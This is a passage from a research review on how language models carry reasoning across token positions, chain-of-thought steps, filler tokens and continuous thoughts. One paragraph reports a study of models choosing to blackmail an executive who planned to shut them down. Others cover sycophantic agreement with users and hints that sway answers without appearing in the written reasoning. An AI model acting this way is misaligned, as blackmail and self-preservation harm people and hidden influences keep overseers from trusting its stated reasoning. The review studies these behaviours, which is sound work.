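The last position's vector does not summarize the whole text, however. In another experiment, one copy of Llama-3.1-8B read some background text and another copy read a question about it. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, the second copy scored 0.19 out of 1 with only the question and 0.74 when it could also read the text. Replacing its last vector with the first copy's lowered the score to 0.15, perhaps because this overwrote information about the question. Averaging the two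 vectors gave 0.19 and adding them gave 0.20, about the same as with only the question. But the second copy scored 0.69 when it could attend to the first copy's keys and values at all the text's positions, in 70% of the layers. The first copy was not given the question, so nothing would have led it to gather the relevant facts at its last position, but they were still available at the earlier positions.

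### What is built in and what is learned

The last position produces the output by construction, but training determines which positions it reads from and at which layers. Llama-3-8B can collect the numbers of a sum in two layers, while GPT-J needs about eight. The roles also don't have to belong to fixed indices. Darade and Thorat trained their models with the labelled fields for $N$, $B$ and $D$ in all six possible orders, so the models had to find each number by its label.

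Causal tracing has found that the last token of a subject's name is important even in two models without a causal mask. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tested models that fill in masked tokens and can attend in both directions. It found the same two sites as in models with a causal mask, at the last token of the name and at the position of the answer. The mask therefore may not fully explain the last token's importance. Under a causal mask, only the last token of the name can attend to the whole name, but in these models the first token can too. One of the models, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and could have inherited the pattern, but the developers of the other, LLaDA, trained it from scratch.

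The last subject token can therefore have this role without a causal mask, although a mask may strengthen the role. The effects in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out than in comparable models with a mask, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at the last token of the name, but they worked well at the first too.

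## Do some steps of a written chain of thought carry more of the reasoning?

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each written token becomes a new position that later positions can attend to, so the text can carry results forward. Researchers have used two tests, which measure different things, to find which part of the chain matters most. When they corrupt the text, the end usually seems to matter most, but when they copy internal vectors out of it, the beginning does.

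A problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, illustrates the difference. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make? A chain of thought might read: "Janet has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left. She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. The answer is 18."

### Corrupting a step

In a corruption test, researchers give the model a question and a finished chain of thought with errors added to some steps, then measure how far accuracy falls. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) divided GSM8K chains into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, for example by swapping plus and minus signs or adding one to the numbers. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 97% of the problems correctly with intact chains and 6% with the question alone. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but errors in the last third cut it to 21%.

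These chains end with a line such as "The answer is 18", and errors in the last third change that line too, so a model that simply copied it would produce the same pattern even if the last steps did not do most of the reasoning. When Garcia removed only the answer line and repeated the test, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76. The largest drop, 6.3 points, now came from errors in the middle third.

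Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often two models gave the right answer.

| Chain given to the model | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, right answer line | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong reasoning, right answer line | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right reasoning, wrong answer line | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong reasoning, wrong answer line | 2% | 4.7% |

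The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning, but the reasoning still affected the models' answers. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), which showed or hid final answers in prompts, likewise found that performance depended mainly on the answers.

The line's influence also depends on its position. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question. The effect therefore requires both the answer's wording and its position.

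In the same test, errors at the beginning can matter most when the chain has a different layout. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose chains define the important quantities at the start and never state the answer. Errors in the first third cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 80% to 3%, while errors in either of the other thirds left it at 70% or more. These problems also differ from GSM8K in other ways, so removing the answer line is the cleaner comparison.

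Replacing the answer line can itself affect accuracy. In Qwen 2.5 7B, putting a neutral sentence in its place cut accuracy from 60.6% to 27.3% before Garcia introduced any errors. Among the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with the answer line and by 10.5 points without it.

Larger models relied less on the answer line. In the test where Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter version did so 6% of the time and the 32-billion version 1%. Garcia tested nothing larger, so the problem may be much smaller in today's leading models.

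Garcia recommends three precautions for corruption tests. Researchers should first check that the model does much better with the chain than with the question alone, since otherwise it may not be using the chain. They should also record where the chains state the answer, and ideally repeat the test without that statement. Finally, they should corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately and report all three results. Garcia's experiment follows a method that Tamera Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, but with different models and data. It shows that the method can mislead, but it does not show that their conclusions were wrong.

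### Reading a chain and writing one

A corruption test shows how a model reads a finished chain, which may differ from how it reaches an answer while writing. Garcia therefore stopped Qwen 2.5 3B after each step of its own chain and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete chains. The model had not settled on an answer at the start, so the steps it wrote probably helped it to find one. (Extra positions might help even if they held only filler, which is the subject of the next section.)

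*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gradual build-up inside the model. It uses problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the model solves by writing "B = 5", then "A = 1 + 5", then "A = 6". In Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear formula recovered the value of A with at most 18% accuracy from the vectors in the question and at least 97% from the vectors in the chain.

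They also copied blocks of vectors from one problem's run into another's. Replacing vectors late in the chain changed the final answer to that of the problem they were copied from, but replacing those in the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent equation that stated the value it needed. For example, the final answer depended mainly on "A = 1 + 5" rather than "B = 5". These chains restate every value just before using it, so the reliance on recent steps may partly result from the format.

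### Copying the vector at one token

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching to look for the information that solves a problem. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama solved 84.6% of the problems and Qwen solved 89.2%. When prompted for the final number only, they solved 8.7% and 19.8%.

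The researchers then copied the vector at one token of the written chain into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue as usual. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half the layers. At least one copied vector led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. The problems Llama solved this way included all but six of those it had got wrong with a full chain.

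The average success rate of individual patches fell from the beginning of the chain to the end.

| Source of the copied vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |

The kind of token mattered more. In Llama, patches succeeded 41.8% of the time when they came from verbs, 36.1% when they came from entities (such as "Janet" and "ducks"), and only 13.2% when they came from operands (the numbers that go into a calculation). The order was the same in Qwen, at 47.4%, 39.6% and 11.5%. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) warns that results for single tokens can be noisy, but these averages cover a very large number of patches.

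The model's output after the patch helps explain why a verb near the start, before any calculation, is a better source than the numbers. In one problem, a bamboo plant is 20 feet tall and grows 30 inches a day, and the model must find when it will reach 600 inches. Llama's original chain divided 600 by 30 and left out the plant's present height. After a patch from the verb "find", the model converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted this from 600, divided by 30 and correctly answered 12. The copied vector may simply have made the model work through the problem despite the instruction to give only a number, so it need not have contained the number 12.

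The averages support this reading. Llama answered correctly 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% when a patch led to a bare answer, not much better than the 8.7% without any patch. Patches from the first quarter produced full reasoning more than twice as often as patches from the last (21.9% against 9.8%). Patches from numbers usually produced a bare answer. However, early patches and patches from verbs also did better among the cases with full reasoning, so their vectors may carry something more useful than a signal to start calculating.

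The early tokens lost their advantage when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch. The last quarter of the chain then recovered the most problems, although the researchers had to try at least 50 combinations of token position and layer. With more room to write, the best single combination in the first quarter recovered 71% or 80% of the problems, depending on the limit, while no single combination in the other quarters recovered more than 24%.

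### Why one successful patch is weak evidence

This kind of patch doesn't isolate the token's information, because the model still has access to the whole question and can continue calculating. A success rate above 99% therefore doesn't show that single tokens nearly always contain the solution.

The figure also depends on how many patches the researchers tried. A GSM8K chain from Llama has about 180 tokens, so with 16 layers there are roughly 2,900 patches per problem. If each had an independent chance $p$ of giving the right answer, the chance that at least one of $n$ would succeed is

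$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n = 2{,}900$, a $p$ of 0.2% gives 99.7%. Real patches are not independent, because neighbouring vectors in a chain are similar, and their average success rate was far above 0.2%. The calculation shows only that a figure above 99% would be possible even if almost every patch failed. The average rates in the table are more informative. Picking out a patch that works also requires the right answer, which the model doesn't have.

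Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the copied vectors mattered by replacing each one with a random vector of the same length, using about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems in Llama. Only 20.7% of the patches still gave the right answer. When the replacement kept part of the original direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, 67% gave the right answer. The content therefore matters for most successful patches, but about a fifth work even with a vector that contains no information about the problem.

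This control covered only patches that had already succeeded. The researchers left out failed patches because random vectors would turn some of them into successes by chance, but the same effect could have raised the 99% figure. A more direct comparison would try thousands of random vectors on every problem and count the problems solved at least once. That count could be high, since random vectors in the control succeeded about 135 times per problem on average, though these successes may be concentrated in the easier problems.

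Two of the researchers, Mehrafarin and Konstas, extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about dates, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They report that an average of 17% of the vectors they tried in Llama, and 28% in Qwen, led to the right answer. For each question, they averaged the successful vectors and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. Turning the vector at the last position of the direct-answer prompt to point in the resulting direction raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with a written chain of thought.

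That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the researchers used the correct answer to each question to decide which vectors counted as successful. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. So a helpful direction exists for most questions, but nobody has yet shown how a model could find it without knowing the answer.

### Rewriting the chain from one sentence onwards

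A third method changes the chain without inserting artificial errors or vectors. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a chain just before a sentence and let the model write the rest again 100 times. They compared the resulting answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

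Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence $S_i$ stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes a different sentence $T_i$ in its place. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same as $S_i$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different.

"Thought Anchors" measured how much each sentence influenced the final answer in 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The chains came from ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each, and averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence on the answer than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

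One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. An older test, which makes the model stop and answer immediately, does not detect the importance of this sentence because the calculation comes later. Across the 20 chains, that older test ranked calculations highest.

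Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a similar method with 50 continuations from each step. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the model's original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were relatively rare and hard to recognise from the text. In one chain, a suggestion that the problem setup might contain an error changed nothing, but a similar remark about the coordinates of one point uncovered a mistake and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), which tested importance by removing steps, found that the model's internal representation of importance had little correlation with a step's position, length or type. Some steps therefore matter much more than others, but they don't occupy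 a fixed place in the chain.

### When the influence is spread out

Rewriting a chain of thought from one sentence onward can miss an important idea if the model generates it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by rewriting repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the whole chain. They studied chains that led to blackmail in a scenario where the company email a model handles shows that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. With a single rewrite, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. With repeated rewriting, sentences that contained plans for the blackmail had a clear effect, while sentences about self-preservation had almost none.

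In the same study, inserting sentences that the researchers had written or taken from other chains, such as expressions of doubt, changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. Models often ignore or override text that doesn't fit their own reasoning, so a corruption test, which inserts an artificial error, can make a step look less important than it is.

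The effect of planted hints was more spread out across the chain. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint seems to have biased many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less frequently when it had seen a hint.

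*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found a more concentrated effect in chains that wrongly agreed with a user. Of these, 87% had at least one sentence that strongly influenced the answer, compared with 13% of correct chains. These sentences most often came 5–15% of the way through the chain, and they mentioned the user ten times as often as the influential sentences in correct chains. Perhaps openly deferring to someone concentrates the influence in one sentence, while a hint that the model never mentions affects the answer through many sentences.

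### Early or late?

The results for the beginning and the end of a chain are compatible because the model can do different things after each intervention. In a corruption test, it reads a finished chain and can copy the answer from the end. After a patch from an early token, it often has enough tokens left to work out the solution again. If it has to answer within a few tokens, vectors from late tokens do better because they are closer to the answer.

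Rewriting also lets the model finish its reasoning, which helps explain an apparent conflict about when the answer is settled. Du and colleagues found that in 61% of its chains, Qwen3 1.7B with its longer reasoning mode on was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But when Garcia made Qwen 2.5 3B answer right after the first step, it was correct only 2% of the time. The models and problems differ, but one model could produce both results if it needs the remaining steps to answer and reliably writes them.

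Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer at the end of each step. The probability often jumped to a high level in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The end of a chain can therefore add nothing to the model's own answer, even though a smaller model that reads the finished chain may depend on its last line.

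A step can also be essential without standing out in any of these tests. If we change the 9 in Janet's chain to a 10, a small model may still answer 18 because the last line gives that answer. If we cut the chain before the sentence with the 9, the model will probably work out again that nine eggs are left and write it in different words, so the rewriting test gives the sentence an importance near zero. A vector copied from the number 9 may also do worse than one copied from "has", because it is less likely to start a new calculation. The model may still be unable to reach 18 without working out somewhere that nine eggs are left.

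## Do filler tokens divide the work or share it?

Some models answer better when a row of meaningless tokens, such as dots, separates the question from the answer. These filler tokens contain no information about the question, so they may help by giving the model more positions to compute in. The model could divide the work, with different dots holding different intermediate results, or interchangeable dots could share it, each doing much the same thing. On simple sums, one large model seems to divide the work among groups of dots rather than single dots. Experiments on a second model seem to favour sharing, but most could have given the same results if the work were divided.

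### Why meaningless tokens are a clean test

A position's role is usually hard to separate from its token's role, as with the full stop at the end of a sentence. But in a row of fifty dots, every position starts from the same embedding. If the third dot does something that the thirtieth doesn't, the reason must be its place in the row or the information it receives through attention. The third dot is closer to the question and has only two dots before it, and any division of labour must come from differences like these.

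Some researchers use less uniform filler, such as "1 2 3 4" or a list of animals. This filler is the same for every question, so it still can't reveal the answer. But it puts a different token at each position, so a role could belong to the token rather than the position.

Under the causal mask, filler must also come after the question to hold any information about it. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler before the question gave no benefit on tasks where filler after the question did.

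### More width but no more depth

In each layer, a position can use the previous layer's output at other positions. Adding 50 dots to the input of a 60-layer model gives it 3,000 more updates, one for each dot in each layer. But a chain of steps from the question to the answer can still pass through at most 60 layers, however often it moves from one dot to another. A written chain of thought avoids this limit because each written token goes back into the model at the bottom layer. Continuous thoughts also avoid it, because they feed a hidden vector back in as the next input. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares using filler to making a model's layers larger, and using a chain of thought to adding layers.

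*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and enough filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if it can be as wide as necessary. Researchers believe that many step-by-step problems fall outside this class, such as finding whether a route connects two points in a network. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise describes filler as strictly less powerful than a chain of thought, but more powerful than no extra tokens.

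Filler should therefore help most when a problem splits into parts that don't depend on each other, such as looking up two facts. It might also help with a step-by-step problem if the extra width lets the model finish some steps in fewer layers.

### The early failures

The first tests mostly found no benefit from filler tokens. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, reported that filler didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, while GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others. The vectors that a model computes at filler tokens can store information about the task in progress, even though the tokens themselves are fixed and meaningless. One reader of Sachan's post considered only the tokens when arguing that filler should never help.

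In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a model can learn to use filler tokens. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, to say whether a list contains three numbers whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With 12 numbers in the list, the model reached 66% accuracy, which is close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% when dots came before the answer.

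The puzzle suits filler because the model can test all the pairs at the same time. In the solution Pfau and colleagues had in mind, the work would be completely divided among the dots. At each dot, the model would add one pair of numbers and look for a third that completes the sum. At the answer position, it would only have to check whether any of these searches had succeeded.

To test whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the final attention layer of the trained model and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the original 184. The lists in this test had 14 numbers, which form 91 pairs, so about half the dots would be enough if each handled a different pair. On an easier version that the model could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.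 The results fit a division of labour well, but the researchers did not intervene on single dots to confirm which dot handled which pair.

The model also needed examples with the pair sums written out in place of the dots to learn this. These made up half of its training data. When every training example had only dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. Training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach the model to use dots either.

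### Benefits without special training

More recent models can benefit without any such training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tried six kinds of filler on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, but this was the best result from many combinations of filler type and length, so it probably overstates the typical gain. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little. Filler worked best just before the word "Answer:". When filler came after that word, the model tended to continue the filler instead of answering.

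Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that filler tokens improved accuracy in larger models that had to answer maths problems immediately. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 907 fairly easy competition problems from 45.2% to 51.0%. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised it from 46.8% to 58.7%. Repeating the problem several times worked about as well.

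Greenblatt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and this alone might have improved its accuracy. When a reader raised this possibility, Greenblatt tried other wordings. Accuracy was 50.4% with no explanation of the filler and 51.1% with the filler described as a distraction. When the model was told to expect filler but got none, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the original level. The filler itself therefore produced nearly all of the gain.

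Not every model benefited from filler tokens. On the arithmetic problems, DeepSeek V3 went from 16.7% to 18.0% and Qwen3-235B from 16.2% to 15.0%, and neither change was statistically significant. Researchers have since looked more closely at what happens at the filler positions in these two models than in any others.

### Two facts in different dots

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with clear intermediate results. The table shows accuracy without and with filler. The type and length of the filler vary by task, and the equations given to Kimi K2 were slightly easier.

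| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

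They looked for the intermediate results with the logit lens, a method that converts the vector at any position and layer directly into scores for vocabulary entries. For the example in the second row, these results are 74 for tungsten, 6 for carbon and 80 for the sum. With ten dots, the first number was most often readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

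Without filler, the sum was readable at the answer position, but the two numbers were harder to read and not clearly separated. The layout with filler was similar in Kimi K2, when counting replaced the dots, and when there were 50 dots instead of ten. On a higher-precision copy of DeepSeek V3, the place where the second number was easiest to read moved by up to four positions. Specific dots, such as the seventh, therefore don't seem to have fixed roles.

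A number can be readable without playing a part in the answer, as the quotient in the number-base experiment showed, so Brauer and colleagues transplanted keys and values between prompts. In one-fact addition, they paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts, and copied the filler's keys and values from one prompt, the donor, into the other. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens and came first in 13% of cases. In the systems of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th and came first in 6.4% of cases.

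For two-fact addition, they tested whether the effect came from the dots where each number was readable. They used 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions. The first number was the top-scoring number in at least one layer in more than 15% of examples at 12 of these positions, and the same was true of the second number at 16. They then transplanted different sets of positions between prompts that differed in only one of the two facts.

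| Fact that differs | Positions transplanted | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

This is strong evidence against equal sharing. If every dot held the same information, 41 of them should have had more effect than 12, but the 41 had less than a fifth as much. Although the dots start out identical, some come to matter much more than others for a given fact.

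The division isn't complete, though. Brauer and colleagues allowed a position to count for both numbers, and they give the hypothetical case of one that shows the first number in 50% of examples and the second in 35%. Because one fact was always the same in both prompts, the transplants couldn't show whether a position also held that fact. Stricter thresholds left fewer positions and a weaker effect, which suggests each number is spread over several dots. The dots within the group of 12 may therefore share the work, perhaps by holding copies of the same number.

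Three of the 53 positions presumably hold something other than a dot, such as the label "Filler:" in the prompt. If any of these were among the 12, part of the effect could come from what the token is rather than from its position in the row.

The transplants also don't show that this layout causes the improvement in accuracy. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two-fact addition by only three points, and even a transplant of all 53 positions rarely made the donor's answer rank first. The model can still read both elements directly in the question. It may use the dots partly because they are available, without needing them for most sums.

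### When no single position seems to matter

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found something different in Qwen3-235B. In most of their experiments on the mechanism, the model had to count the variables in a short piece of code, with 100 filler tokens before the answer. A list of animals as filler helped a lot, while the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) helped only a little. The researchers tried to find out why the animals helped more.

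They first mixed the two kinds of filler, animals and Fibonacci numbers. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animals alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. They conclude that early filler positions matter more than late ones. That explains the first result, but if only the early positions mattered, the reverse order should have done about as well as Fibonacci numbers alone. The switch from numbers to animals may itself have hurt performance.

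They then copied residual stream vectors from a run with animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers, at one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap in performance this closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}}$$

Copying the whole row of filler gave these results.

| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
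| Recovery | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Copying the vector at a single position closed almost none of the gap. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the useful signal begins in early layers and is spread across the whole row of filler tokens.

The high recovery in early layers is weak evidence about where the useful computation takes place. At layer 0, the vectors contain little more than the tokens themselves, so copying all of them is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers in the prompt with animals. This would close most of the gap wherever the computation took place. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that the early vectors may influence later computation without containing any useful result. The fall in recovery between layers 30 and 70 is more informative because it suggests that the answer position gets the information it uses from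 the filler in those layers, after which better filler no longer helps.

A third experiment tested whether a linear probe could predict the right answer from the average of the vectors across the filler. At layer 75, the probe's accuracy was 70.0% with animals as filler, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe applied to the vector at a single position gave no useful predictions.

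This result is consistent with the positions sharing the answer, each holding a trace too faint to read by itself, but also with a perfect division of the work. The task was counting, and an average can add up separate contributions. Suppose the code has three variables, and three of 100 filler positions each record a 1 for a different variable while the rest record 0. The average is 0.03, and with four variables it would be 0.04. The average therefore gives the count exactly, although any one position holds only a 1 or a 0 and reveals almost nothing about the count.

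### Filler that can't read the question

Baherwani and colleagues also blocked attention from the filler to other parts of the prompt, this time on four-digit multiplication. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the filler could not attend to anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%.

Under this mask, the vectors at the filler positions can't contain any part of the multiplication, so the filler must have helped in some way other than dividing or sharing the calculation. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may change how attention is distributed or shift the distances between positions. The mask could also have created a new attention sink, since in Llama-2-7B a token becomes one when it can't attend to any earlier token. But that wouldn't explain why filler helps without the mask.

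They also blocked the filler from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, to see which part mattered. In these runs, accuracy without filler was about 40–42%. Stopping the filler tokens from attending to each other lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 48.1%, and stopping them from attending to the question lowered it from 50.4% to 49.5%. These drops could be noise, because accuracy on the same unmasked prompt varied from 47.2% to 50.8% between runs. There is stronger evidence that filler still helps when masked, since every masked version scored at least six points higher than no filler.

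### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies differ mainly in what the researchers copied. Brauer and colleagues kept the filler the same and changed a fact in the question, so their transplants show where the model stores that fact. Baherwani and colleagues changed the filler and apparently kept the question the same, so their patches show what makes one kind of filler better than another. If so, copying the vector at one animal name adds no new fact about the problem. Like changing one word in a list of a hundred, it would probably have little effect even if every position held a separate result.

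The number of positions transplanted also matters. Brauer and colleagues report only transplants of 12 or more positions. If each of the 12 contributed equally, transplanting one would raise the donor's answer by about five ranks. If the dots hold copies of the same number, transplanting one might do nothing, because the other 11 would still supply the original. A test that counts right answers would probably miss a five-rank change, so a single-position test on DeepSeek V3 might also find nothing.

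The tasks also differ. Two-fact addition is easy to divide because its two look-ups don't depend on each other. Counting variables can be divided too, but the parts are harder to name, and Baherwani and colleagues looked only for the final count. A model may also organise the work differently when the filler has a different word at every position than when it is a row of identical dots.

The results are therefore compatible, but the two models may use filler in different ways. Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication doesn't require the filler to attend to the question. Brauer and colleagues didn't block the filler from attending to the question in DeepSeek V3, so some of that model's gain could have the same unknown cause. Their transplants do show that information about the question at the dots can influence the answer, but the experiments on Qwen3-235B provide no comparable evidence either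 way.

### An experiment that could decide

The best test would run the same transplants on both models, using two-fact addition and identical dots, with prompts that differ in both facts. Suppose the original prompt is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80), and the donor prompt is to add those of gold and oxygen (79 + 8 = 87). We would use a separate set of questions to find the dots where the first number is readable, then transplant only those dots. If they hold only the first number, the model's answer should move towards 79 + 6 = 85, which is not the answer to either prompt. If they hold both numbers, it should move towards 87.

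Repeating the test with one dot, then two, four, eight and twelve would show how much the dots within a group duplicate each other. Random groups of the same sizes would provide a comparison. If the dots share the work equally, the result should depend only on the group's size, so a random group should do as well as a chosen one.

Finally, we would block the dots from attending to the question and measure accuracy again. If the gain from filler disappears, it depends on information the dots get from the question, and the transplants can show how the dots divide that information. If the gain remains, as it did for Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the facts stored in the dots don't explain it, even if the model divides those facts neatly among them.

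## Does each continuous thought do a separate step?

Continuous thoughts usually don't each do a separate step, as far as researchers can tell. They are hidden vectors that some models take as their next inputs instead of writing out their reasoning. In small models trained on arithmetic, these vectors often contain intermediate results, but several may contain the same result. On logic puzzles, multiple-choice questions and images, models often do just as well when researchers replace or remove the vectors.

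### How Coconut and CODI work

When a model writes a chain of thought, it turns its output vector at each position into a word, then looks up that word's embedding as the next input. Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), skips the word and feeds the output vector straight back in:

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, \ldots, K-1$$

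Here $x$ is the question, followed by a marker that starts the reasoning. $F$ is the whole transformer, which outputs the top layer's vector at the last position, and $e_t$ is the input at the $t$-th thought. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. Because each thought's input is computed from the previous output, the thoughts add depth as well as width, unlike filler tokens. After a fixed number $K$ of thoughts, often six, a second marker ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer.

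Coconut first trains the model on written solutions, then replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts, one step at a time from the beginning. On school maths problems, two thoughts replace each step. In the problem about Janet's ducks, the first two thoughts would replace "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and the next two "9 × 2 = 18". Training only rewards the model for predicting the remaining text, so the first two thoughts need not contain the 9, even though they replace the step that computes it.

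*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has no such link between thoughts and steps. It trains one model to do two tasks at once. As a teacher, the model reads a written solution before answering, and as a student it produces six thoughts instead. Training pulls the student's vectors at the colon in "The answer is:" towards the teacher's. Here $g$ is a small learned network. With GPT-2 as the base model, CODI solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.1% for a model that writes its steps and 19.1% for one that answers directly.

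### Vectors that look like steps

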